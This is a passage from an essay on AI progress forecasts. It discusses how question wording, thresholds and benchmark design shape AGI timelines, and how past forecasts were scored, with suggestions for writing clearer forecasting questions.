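Forecasts about AI in general have the same problem on a larger scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

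Jobs are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of particular jobs that seemed hard to automate. Whatever the cause, each date reflected the wording of the question as much as the opinion of researchers, so quoting only one was misleading.

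Recent forecasts are much earlier than the survey's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In November 2026 Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that he gave it a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. His co-founder Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as covering the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* reported that he expects AGI within two to three years.

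The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

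These milestones differ greatly in difficulty, but their forecast dates are only a year or two apart. The time between two thresholds is the gap in capability divided by the speed of progress, so a forecaster who expects very fast progress will put them close together. Fast progress is also why AlphaFold 2 passed AlQuraishi's two thresholds at once. Definitions still matter for forecasts about a fixed year. The upper end of the AI Futures Project's range for beating top experts is the same as Legg's forecast for matching typical people, so the two must disagree about the speed of progress and not only use different definitions.

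A revision earlier in 2026 shows how changing the threshold alone can affect a forecast. The AI Futures Project has a milestone called Automated Coder, an AI that could take over all the programming at an AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had thought this would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered the requirement to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical model with an 80% horizon of two hours, assuming steady doubling and a 2,000-hour working year.

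| Required horizon | Wait if horizons double every 5.5 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 64 months | 46 months |
| One year | 55 months | 40 months |

Lowering the required horizon makes the forecast date six to nine months earlier, even if progress is no faster. That may be a reasonable correction, since nobody knows what horizon the job requires. But people who follow these forecasts should check whether a new date reflects faster progress or a lower requirement.

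### Scoring past forecasts

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most people had underestimated AI progress, especially the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

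How large a forecasting error looks depends on what is being measured. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. His miss looks far worse, but a modest error about capability, or about a few months' timing, can become an error of 60 points because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then very fast through the middle of the scale.

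Todd's results are good evidence that forecasters should have expected faster progress over those 18 months, but weaker evidence about who will forecast best next. The questions all cover the same period, and one burst of progress can make all the cautious forecasts wrong. Company leaders may have come closest because they knew more, or because they are always optimistic and progress happened to be fast this time. A period of slower progress would help distinguish these explanations.

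### Writing better questions

Forecasting the score itself, and not only whether it will pass a threshold, would reduce many of these problems. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had expected the best median GDT_TS in 2022 to follow a normal curve with a mean of about 75 and a standard deviation of 8. That would imply a 73% chance of passing 70, 27% of passing 80 and 3% of passing 90. Readers who disagreed about what counts as solved could each use the probability for their own threshold. Evaluators can grade such a forecast with the continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for ensemble forecasts and which gives partial credit for near misses. AlQuraishi's experience suggests giving high scores more probability than a normal curve does, in case one team finds a much better method.

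The question also has to specify how the test will be run. For example, whether GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 pass 90% depends on whether the adapted setup counts. For an AI agent, the criteria should name the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts and any limit on time or cost. They should also cover what happens if the test changes or nobody takes it. If the CASP question had been void unless an Alphabet company entered, the 90% forecast would have been about the quality of that company's program.

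Naming the test cases is harder, because a fixed set of public examples can end up in a model's training data. A question writer can instead specify how the cases will be chosen. For proteins, the cases could be all single chains that the Protein Data Bank releases in a given month, with separate results for those that have no close relative among earlier structures. This rule would have avoided the uncertainty over what "representative" means in the 2040 market, and it would prevent a change in CASP's choice of targets from being mistaken for a change in ability.

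Before publishing a threshold, the writer should find out what score a second experiment, a skilled person or a corrected answer key would get. If nobody has measured such a ceiling, the writer can define success relative to it, for example as agreeing with the reference as closely as an independent experiment does.

Vague forecasts by companies benefit from the same treatment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" as a claim that events could prove wrong, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate predates the models of late 2026. The post's complaint that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions still matters, because without them nobody can tell whether a forecast is on course before its deadline.

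However, precise criteria can be too strict. The question about a breakthrough before 2031 stayed open for years after most specialists thought the breakthrough had happened. A question writer can reduce this risk by asking one question about a measured score and another about the judgment of a named group. "Will CASP's organisers say that structure prediction is solved for single chains?" would have resolved Yes in 2020, regardless of how the stricter question resolved.
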